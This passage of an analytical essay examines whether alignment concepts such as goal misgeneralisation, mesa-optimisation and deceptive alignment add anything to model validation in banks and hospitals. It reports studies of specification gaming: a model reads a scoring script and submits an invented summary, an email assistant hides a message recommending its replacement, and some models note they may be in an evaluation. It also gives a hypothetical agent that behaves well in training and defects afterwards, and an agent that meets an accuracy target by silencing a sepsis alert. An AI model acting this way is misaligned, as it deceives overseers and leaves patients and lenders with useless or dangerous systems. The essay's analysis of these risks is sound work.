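All the failures described so far could happen without the model having an aim of its own. Lenders, doctors, contestants and house owners had the aims, and the model only produced numbers. Some alignment terms instead refer to faults within the trained system, in what it searches for or conceals.

### Definitions from research on agents

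Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, with a reward for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. The reward had been correct throughout. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Their formal definition requires a low reward in the new conditions and

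p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

where τ is the path the agent took. The left side is the probability of that path if something is pursuing a reward, and the right side is its probability under a fixed rule that pursues nothing.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) drop the requirement that the system be an agent. They define goal misgeneralisation as behaviour that fits a different task from the intended one in a new setting, when a little tuning would be enough to make the model do the intended task there. The model needs no internal representation of a goal. For example, they gave the language model Gopher ten worked sums, each with two unknown values that it had to ask for. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknown values, it asked "What's 6?"

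Under this definition, the first Epic sepsis model might qualify, since its behaviour fitted the task of predicting whether doctors suspected sepsis. But a little tuning probably wouldn't have made it detect sepsis before doctors did, because a comparison model that didn't use doctors' orders was barely better than guessing at that stage. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that capability and goal are hard to separate in supervised learning, and for a predictor, calling the same fault a "shortcut" avoids having to separate them.

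Whether a model is a mesa-optimiser depends on its internal structure. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it is not an optimiser because it does not search. A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that is itself an optimiser. Its own objective, called the mesa-objective, may differ from the base objective, which is the loss or reward used in training.

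Deceptive alignment is a hypothetical result of such a difference. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching corner A, but its mesa-objective is to reach corner B in as many of five runs as possible. Going to B in the first run would lead training to change its objective, so it would reach B only once. If it goes to A during the two training runs and to B afterwards, it reaches B three times. Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for this behaviour:

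- The mesa-objective extends beyond the next parameter update.
- The system has a model of the objective by which training selects it.
- It expects the threat of modification to end.

### The argument from fixed data

A simple argument against applying these ideas to tabular and time-series models is that such models gain nothing from influencing the world and have no reason to hide an aim. Their training data are fixed, their loss rewards only accuracy, and they have no information about being tested.

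The pretraining of a prior-fitted network supports much of this. In Lv and colleagues' formulation of the objective, the network's parameters affect only its predictions, not the artificial tables, so the only way to lower the loss is to predict better.

This argument is strong on what training rewards but weaker on what kind of network results. Many internal computations could give the same accurate predictions, and therefore the same loss. We have to look inside the network to find out whether it is running a search.

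### A learning algorithm inside one pass

In-context learning is the most plausible place to find one. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most foundation models, to predict the next value in synthetic series. They proposed that, within a single pass, the network fits a small model Φ to the series it has been given, by reducing

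L(Φ) = ½ Σ (sₜ₊₁ − Φsₜ)²

For the series 1, 2, 4, the examples are "1 is followed by 2" and "2 is followed by 4". Starting from Φ = 0, one step of gradient descent with step size 0.1 gives

Φ = 0.1 × (1×2 + 2×4) = 1

so the forecast after 4 is 4. Further steps give Φ = 1.5 and 1.75, and the forecast rises to 6 and then 7, approaching the correct 8. A simplified attention layer can perform the first step exactly. It multiplies each past value by the latest one, uses the products to weight the values that followed, and adds them up: 0.1 × (1×4×2 + 2×4×4) = 4.

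The trained networks showed signs of this procedure. The researchers could read the previous value from the first layer's output, as expected if the network had paired each value with its successor. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that training leads to one such gradient step if the data meet a certain condition. It also proves that, in general, the trained network will not perform ordinary gradient descent on this problem. The review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) finds overwhelming evidence of mesa-optimisation on simple supervised tasks but very little investigation of complex ones.

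If a forecasting model works this way, it contains an optimiser, but the objective measures only how well Φ fits the numbers in the input, with no term for tomorrow's sales or the model's own survival. This objective can still differ from what the user wants. If growth stops and the series runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 8, the best fit to all four pairs is Φ ≈ 1.25, which gives a forecast of about 10 when the right answer is 8. This error is a poor response to distribution shift and involves no objective beyond fitting the past.

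### What tabular models compute

Research on tabular models has found simpler procedures. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), Biloš, Wilson and colleagues compared three models on 49 classification datasets. TabPFNv2 behaves as if it takes a weighted vote over the labels of the labelled rows, with each row weighted by the attention it receives in a late layer. When the researchers made that attention uniform, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, about the same as always predicting the most common class. TabICLv2 behaves as if it averages the internal representations of each class and picks the class whose average is nearest to the new row.

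Picking the nearer of two averages is a search in a trivial sense, but by that standard nearly every classifier is an optimiser. Biloš and colleagues also caution that their rules describe the models' behaviour, not their internal computation. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports that such models carry out structured computation in several steps, so they could be doing something more elaborate than a vote.

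A long internal search would need depth, and these models seem to need little. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* replaced half the blocks in each of eight models with a single affine map, which only multiplies and adds. AUROC fell by a median of at most 0.002. This is good evidence against a long search with many non-linear steps. It doesn't exclude an inner least-squares fit, because the solution to such a fit is a linear map and the replacement was fitted to each dataset.

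In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in TabPFN-2.5's internal activity that represents the task. Adding such a direction can often change a language model's behaviour. In TabPFN-2.5, adding a direction computed from some rows made almost no difference to predictions for others. Gupta and colleagues infer that the model has no stored representation of the task and computes it from the context each time. That fits the view that these models have no lasting goals, although the test covered only one synthetic task and could have missed other kinds of representation.

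### When selection rewards steering

The argument from fixed data fails once a model's predictions affect the data that developers use to choose the next model. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this with a deliberately small problem. A learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, A and B, which both average zero, so the best predictions are 0 and 0. But whenever the learner's prediction for B exceeds 0.5, the next value of A is exactly 0 and therefore easy to predict.

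| Constant prediction | Expected squared error on A | On B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for both | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 for A, just over 0.5 for B | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The table applies when both numbers normally have a variance of 1. In the long run, the worse prediction for B makes up for its added error by changing what the learner has to predict.

Ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this. Each update reduces the current error and treats the current value of A as fixed, so it pulls the prediction for B back to 0. Krueger and colleagues describe the incentive as present but hidden from the learner. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best. A learner that happened to predict more than 0.5 for B had lower errors, so it was copied. With large populations, the learners often ended up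 steering A, although the loss function had not changed.

This distinction matters for the lender whose interest rates affect defaults. Retraining on each year's records leads to the stable model, which predicts 75 per cent defaults in the riskier group. If the lender instead runs a different version in each of twenty regions and every year copies the versions with the smallest errors, selection favours the model that predicts 83 per cent and pushes more firms into default. No version needs to represent that outcome as a goal, and the lender might think it was only choosing the most accurate forecaster.

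Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's steering benefits another. It worked in the small tests but not in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made users' interests drift faster and further. Context swapping wouldn't help the lender either, because the version is scored on the same loan that the higher interest rate affects.

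These were simulations with very small models, so they show that the mechanism is possible, not how often it occurs. The incentive can arise later, when a company selects models by their results in use, but pretraining on artificial tables doesn't create it.

### Whether a forecaster could recognise a test

A numerical model receives the same kind of input in a test as in use. TabPFN takes a table and a query, returns a probability and keeps no memory of them. This process does not obviously meet any of the three conditions for deceptive alignment.

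Benchmark inputs can still differ from new data in ways that affect a model's behaviour. A forecasting model that was trained on a benchmark's series (contamination) does better on that benchmark than on new data. The result resembles a system that behaves well only when it is being tested, but memorisation explains it without assuming that the model can detect a test.

The argument is weaker for models with richer inputs. Hubinger and colleagues describe a system that forecasts technology shares and receives data on current AI to improve its accuracy. The data might also let it learn about its own situation. This hypothetical example seems more relevant to a forecaster that reads news and company reports than to one that continues a column of prices. Even then, knowing about the test would not be enough for deception unless the model also had an objective that lasts beyond the test.

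### The AI Clinician

Some models trained on medical records do choose actions. The best known is the AI Clinician, published in 2018, which suggests doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. It is a conventional model built for this one task. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, its developers trained it on 17,083 intensive-care patients, divided their records into four-hour blocks and sorted each block into one of 750 patient states. They then used reinforcement learning to estimate which dose in each state led to the most reward.

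In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues explain why they based the reward on 90-day survival and left out short-term targets such as blood pressure. Trials had shown that treatments can improve such measures and still worsen long-term survival, so rewarding them would have risked reward hacking. But a reward based only on survival is the same for a patient who recovers fully and one who survives with failed kidneys. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026), Tan, Chan and colleagues still describe rewards as hard to specify, because the outcomes that matter are sparse and delayed, and structured records miss much of a patient's course.

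Testing the policy was harder than choosing the reward. The developers couldn't let it treat patients, so they estimated its value from what doctors had done. Importance sampling gives each patient's history the weight

weight = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

where π is the new policy's probability of choosing action a in state s, and b is the doctors' probability. Histories in which the doctors acted as the policy would have acted count for more.

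Suppose doctors leave 60 mild cases untreated, of whom 3 die, and treat 40 severe cases, of whom 16 die. Mortality is 19 per cent. An estimate for a policy of never treating anyone gives every treated patient a weight of zero, so the policy's estimated mortality is 3 out of 60, or 5 per cent. If 36 of the severe cases would have died without treatment, its real mortality would be 39 per cent. The estimate is a proxy that a search over policies could easily exploit.

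Jeter and colleagues reported this problem when they tried to reproduce the AI Clinician. In most of their runs, giving no drugs scored better than the doctors' treatment. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the estimate for the no-drug policy covers only the healthiest patients, and that their own policy doesn't have this bias because it gives more vasopressors than doctors do. They also noted that Jeter's team had used a different model and only 5,366 patients. These are fair points about the AI Clinician, but the first also implies that the method can give a dangerous policy a high score. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) notes the same result in other work on sepsis.

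*Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* summarises the original AI Clinician study as finding that survival was best among patients whose doctors had given roughly the doses the system would have suggested. This evidence has a similar weakness, because those patients may simply have been easier to treat. Komorowski and colleagues themselves wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly.

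### Treatment policies since then

The developers have moved towards prospective testing. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four clinical hazards to check the system's advice against. Veeva's registry entry *AI Clinician XP2* describes a study with 64 participants at two sites, in which intensive-care doctors evaluate the system as it runs in real time. Such a study can reveal dangerous suggestions, but not whether following the advice saves lives.

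Newer policies are also mostly based on old records. A 2025 study called OVISS used records from more than 14,000 patients to learn when to start vasopressin, a second-line drug for septic shock. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, gives the study's projected odds ratio for death as 0.81. By a standard calculation, a hidden factor could explain that whole benefit if it were linked to both the treatment and death by risk ratios of about 1.46. A doctor's unrecorded impression of how ill a patient looks could plausibly be linked that strongly to both.

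A randomised trial called VASSPR addresses much the same question. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a design in which hospitals switch between an early and a late threshold for starting vasopressin, with deaths within 28 days as the main outcome. The trial compares two simple rules and doesn't test the learned policy, but it could show whether earlier treatment helps at all.

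Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) apply the approach to steroids in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) extends it to language models. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* still describes most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment as retrospective and useful mainly for generating hypotheses.

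### Language models trained to reason

Language models contrast most clearly with numerical predictors, because many are trained partly by reinforcement learning and can act through software. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested language models in eight settings where an unintended action earns a high score. In one, a model had to summarise several articles, but one file was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring script, which checked only the format, and submitted an invented summary. In another, an email assistant could hide a message recommending its replacement.

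To isolate the effect of training, one study compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of specification gaming rose by 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in coding settings and 43 per cent elsewhere. Part of the rise reflects greater ability, since some of the models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat before this training.

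Some models also wrote that they might be in an evaluation. This was very rare, but the observed rate is only a lower bound because developers often withhold the reasoning text. A model that can recognise a test meets one requirement for deceiving its testers. The study doesn't show that any model had a lasting hidden objective, and a learned habit of doing whatever scores well would explain most of the results.

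### A language agent that writes the specification

A language agent asked to build a predictor for a bank or hospital can choose the data, the evaluation score and the threshold. Suppose a hospital asks for a sepsis alert that is at least 95 per cent accurate, and 50 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis. The agent runs a prior-fitted network and finds a threshold that catches 40 of them, with 95 false alarms, so the alert is right about 895 patients, or 89.5 per cent. If the agent raises the threshold until the alert never sounds, accuracy rises to 95 per cent, which meets the hospital's target, but the alert is useless.

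The network's probabilities are the same in both cases and may be excellent. Examining its attention layers would not reveal the gaming, because the agent did it when it set the threshold. The agent could also drop patients with incomplete records, or test on a random sample when later patients would be a harder test. A careless human analyst could do all of this, but an agent can try thousands of combinations overnight.

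In coding tasks, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that explicit instructions against a particular exploit usually reduced it but didn't always eliminate it. They didn't test agents that build predictors, but this is the nearest evidence, since building a predictor is mostly coding. A hospital using such an agent can't list every exploit in advance, but it could fix the target, the test period and the weight given to a missed case before the agent starts, and keep the final test data where the agent can't reach them.

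## What alignment terms add to model validation in banks and hospitals

The advice to settle the target, the test period and how serious each error would be before building a model is much older than AI alignment. Banks employ validators to check models independently of the people who built them, and statisticians described most of the failures in this field decades ago. A validator could reasonably ask why anyone needs alignment terms as well.

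### The redundancy objection

The objection has three premises:

1. Statistics, econometrics and model-risk practice already have names for these failures.
2. A new name for a known failure is worth having only if it leads to a test or remedy that the old name doesn't.
3. The alignment names lead to no new test or remedy.

If all three are true, the alignment vocabulary is redundant. It could also do harm, since executives who hear that a model is "misaligned" may look for a fault in the software when the fault is in the target column they approved.

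Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need to regulate AI. The OCC (2026), which regulates national banks in the United States, tells its examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, although AI can amplify existing risks.

| Alignment term | Older counterpart | What differs |
|---|---|---|
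| Intent misspecification | Poor construct validity | Also covers a wrong loss function and constraints that nobody wrote down |
| Specification gaming, reward hacking | Goodhart's law | Reward hacking requires the true objective to fall, so a merely inflated score doesn't count |
| Shortcut | Spurious correlation, leakage through an input | Depends on the user's reasons, so a cue can be a shortcut for one user and good evidence for another |
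| Distribution shift | Dataset shift, structural break | Almost nothing |
| Contamination | Leakage of test data | Happens at the developer, before the user has split any data |
| Performative prediction | Selection bias, the Lucas critique (people respond to a policy, so patterns from before it may not last) | Separates a stable model from an optimal one |
| Mesa-optimisation, deceptive alignment | None that is close | No documented harm in numerical models |

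The table mostly supports the first premise. The last row is an exception, but it gives a bank's validator little to do.

The second premise is too strict. The older names come from different professions, and an analyst who knows leakage well may never have heard of construct validity. That concept was decades old when the Society of Actuaries judged care-management algorithms by how well they predicted cost. A common vocabulary might have helped someone notice the problem, though people can ignore a new name as easily as an old one. Whether the third premise holds depends on what validators already do.

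### Bank guidance since April 2026

For fifteen years the main US text on validation was SR 11-7, issued in 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced it. The agencies describe three parts of validation:

- assessing whether the design, assumptions and choice of data are sound
- comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes
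- monitoring the model as products, clients and markets change

These checks are well suited to detecting distribution shift. Developers may also test a model on data from a later period than the data it was fitted to, which would reveal a credit model that works only when the economy is strong.

The guidance also comes close to describing intent misspecification. The agencies say that development should begin with a clear statement of purpose, and warn that even an accurate model can carry high risk "if it is misapplied or misused". A good validator could use this to challenge the lender who wants full repayment but predicts missed payments in the first year, whereas a less careful one would approve the model because its predictions closely matched the actual missed payments. That comparison also can't show how refused applicants would have behaved.

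Banks are free to do less than this, because the guidance sets no enforceable standards and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe or unlawful practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the same guidance and withdrew the regulator's 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models.

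The agencies' guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. It probably covers a prior-fitted network (PFN) that returns a probability of default, because the agencies define a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. It does not cover a language agent that builds the predictor, even if the agent picks the target column and the threshold.

The OCC's November framework for examiners, which also sets no requirements, is meant mainly for such agents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title uses the OCC's new term for AI, explains that a bank may document what a system is and isn't designed to do, which data it may use and what actions it may take. A bank could use such a list to keep an agent away from the final test data.

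Practice seems uneven. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that regulators have begun to ask about AI in routine examinations. But *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), also from PYMNTS, reports that banks are letting AI score borrowers, often without updating their own rules.

### The duty to explain a refusal

The CFPB, the federal regulator of consumer finance, requires US lenders to disclose their principal reasons for refusing an application. According to a CFPB circular, those reasons must describe the factors the lender actually scored. Telling applicants only that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

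Telling applicants why they were refused can expose a strange model input. If an applicant learns that a lender refused her because of the default rate at her college, she or her state's attorney general can complain.

The duty is much less likely to expose a wrong target. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the official commentary, under which a lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against someone. The lender can write "length of residence", for example, without adding that it was too short. The lender with the first-year target preferred applicants with older debts, because they were the least likely to miss an early payment. If it refused a steady earner, it might give the reason as "existing debts". She would assume that she owed too much, when the model had lowered her score for owing too little. The notice would be accurate, but it would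 leave out the direction of the effect, which was the best clue that the target was wrong.

Federal policy has also moved away from close scrutiny of lending models. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied the notice duty to complex algorithms, and the bureau withdrew it in May 2025. The duty survives because it is in the regulation. But Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the regulation lost its disparate-impact test on 21 July 2026. Federal checks are therefore less likely to catch unequal effects that the notice does not reveal.

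### Medical devices and the EU AI Act

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new review when a manufacturer makes a major change to a cleared medical device, including an AI model. Since 2022, the law has also let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists the intended changes, the tests that each must pass and the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new review. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

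This kind of plan should catch a careless update, such as retraining that raises average accuracy but makes the model miss more cases in children. The manufacturer commits to the tests in advance, so it also can't search for one that the new version happens to pass.

A plan for testing updates to a device would not catch a fault in the tests themselves. If the label for sepsis depends on whether doctors suspected an infection, each update could pass by getting slightly better at predicting doctors' suspicions. The plan covers changes to the device, so changes in the patients need separate monitoring. Some software that advises doctors doesn't legally count as a device, which leaves the hospital to validate it or trust the vendor. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first Epic sepsis model before outsiders had published a large test of it.

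The EU AI Act goes furthest in addressing the choice of prediction target. Its high-risk category includes AI that scores individuals' creditworthiness and AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. Providers of these systems must state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. If a vendor wrote that medical spending measures medical need, a reviewer could at least dispute that assumption. However, a lender could meet the requirement by writing that default measures creditworthiness, without considering affordability or profit.

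The Act also requires providers to limit feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after deployment. It is unclear whether this covers a PFN. Its parameters never change, but a lender that adds each year's approved loans to the context table creates the same loop as a lender that retrains its model.

These duties were due to apply to credit scoring from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

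### Pretraining data that the bank cannot inspect

Foundation models make some validation work harder, whether or not the validator uses alignment terms. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methods, but they still advise banks to understand a bought model's design and the data behind it. For a PFN, this means understanding the program that generated the artificial tables it was trained on. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) explains that these tables play the role that the architecture plays in many specialised models.

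A bank that can't see the generator can still test what the network learned from it. For example, a validator could create tables in which losses on defaulted loans cluster at zero and at the full amount owed, then check whether the network's predictions show both clusters. Such tests cover only the patterns that the validator thinks of.

Better disclosure would help. Crosman (2026), in *Do banks need a nutrition label for their AI model data?*, reports that an industry council's scheme for describing data and its sources is starting to catch on. Such a label could show that a model's pretraining data included a public loan dataset the bank planned to test it on. New federal guidance on third-party risk is still a proposal, and the agencies extended the comment period in November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*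 (2026).

### One flaw at many institutions

Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three refuse the same creditworthy person is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000, and nearly everyone who deserves a loan can get one somewhere. If all the mistakes come from a flaw in a model that the three share, the figure is 100 in 1,000.

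Lenders using the same PFN would fall somewhere between these extremes, because each supplies its own table of past loans. Even if only half of each lender's mistakes came from the shared model and affected the same people, about 50 in 1,000 would be refused everywhere. Each lender's validators would find a 10 per cent error rate in every case, so they couldn't tell the cases apart.

Under the 2026 guidance, each bank should consider the aggregate risk from its own models, including the risk from models that rely on common data or methods. But only someone who sees many banks can find a flaw that they share, and supervisors are the obvious candidates. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). If examiners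 recorded which pretrained model and release each bank used, they could warn the other banks using a model when one found a fault in it.

### A context table that anyone can edit

Validators usually treat the development data as fixed once a model is approved, while the inputs change every day. A PFN's context table is an input, but it serves as training data.

In a simplified case, a model predicts an applicant's risk from 100 similar past loans, all weighted equally. Seventeen of them ended in default, so the predicted risk is 17 per cent, and the lender refuses anyone above 10 per cent. A colleague then tidies the table by deleting rows with a missing income. This removes nine of the 100 loans, all defaults. The estimate drops to 8/91, or about 9 per cent, and the applicant gets the loan. The network's parameters have not changed, so a check that the bank is still running the approved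 model would pass.

With boosted trees, the same deletion would have had no effect until someone refitted the model, which is when many banks require a review. A bank using a PFN could regain that protection by treating the table as part of the model. It would limit who may edit the table, save a copy of each version, and rerun the model on a fixed set of test applicants before putting a new version into use. A device manufacturer could write similar limits into its change control plan. These are ordinary change control measures that don't require any ideas from alignment.

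### How far the alignment framing answers the objection

A defender of the alignment terms can answer the third premise by arguing that the terms do lead to new checks. People who use them have to write down the intent separately from the specification, and have reason to expect that stronger optimisation will make some failures worse.

Stating an intent adds only a little to the 2026 guidance, which already calls for a statement of purpose. "Predict missed payments in the first year" is an acceptable purpose, and the lender's model fulfils it. An intent must describe what the lender wants from its lending, such as loans that borrowers repay in full, so a validator can compare the model's purpose with it.

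The prediction about optimisation is more useful to validators. They often compare a model with a simpler one, but they normally score both on the same target. The lender's better model predicts missed payments more accurately than the simpler one but eventual defaults less accurately. The lender can discover this only by also scoring both models on defaults, which are closer to what it intends to predict. If the stronger model does better on the target but worse on this second measure, improving its accuracy on the target won't fix the problem.

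The idea behind this test isn't new either. Economists have long warned that stronger incentives for work an employer can measure draw effort away from work it can't. The 2026 guidance does not make the comparison a routine part of validation, and the alignment framing adds a reason to do so.

There is still little evidence that the reversal happens in foundation models. It comes mainly from the training of ECMWF's weather model and from simulations of applicants who alter their details. No bank or hospital has published such a comparison for a foundation model in use. The prediction mostly fails for distribution shift.

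So the objection is right about most of the names but slightly wrong about the tests. A validator could adopt the extra comparison without using the word "alignment", and it need not take much work, because only the cases on which the two models disagree matter. The lender's crude model would fund 250 steady earners whom the better model rejects, and the better model would instead fund 250 people with older debts. If the lender has finished loans to both kinds of borrower, it could look up 50 of each. It should find about 4 defaults among the steady earners and 15 among the people with older debts, a gap too wide to attribute to chance. The second measure is hard to find, since people usually settle for a proxy because they have nothing better. A hospital with no record of medical need would have to pay doctors to assess some patients before it could run the test.
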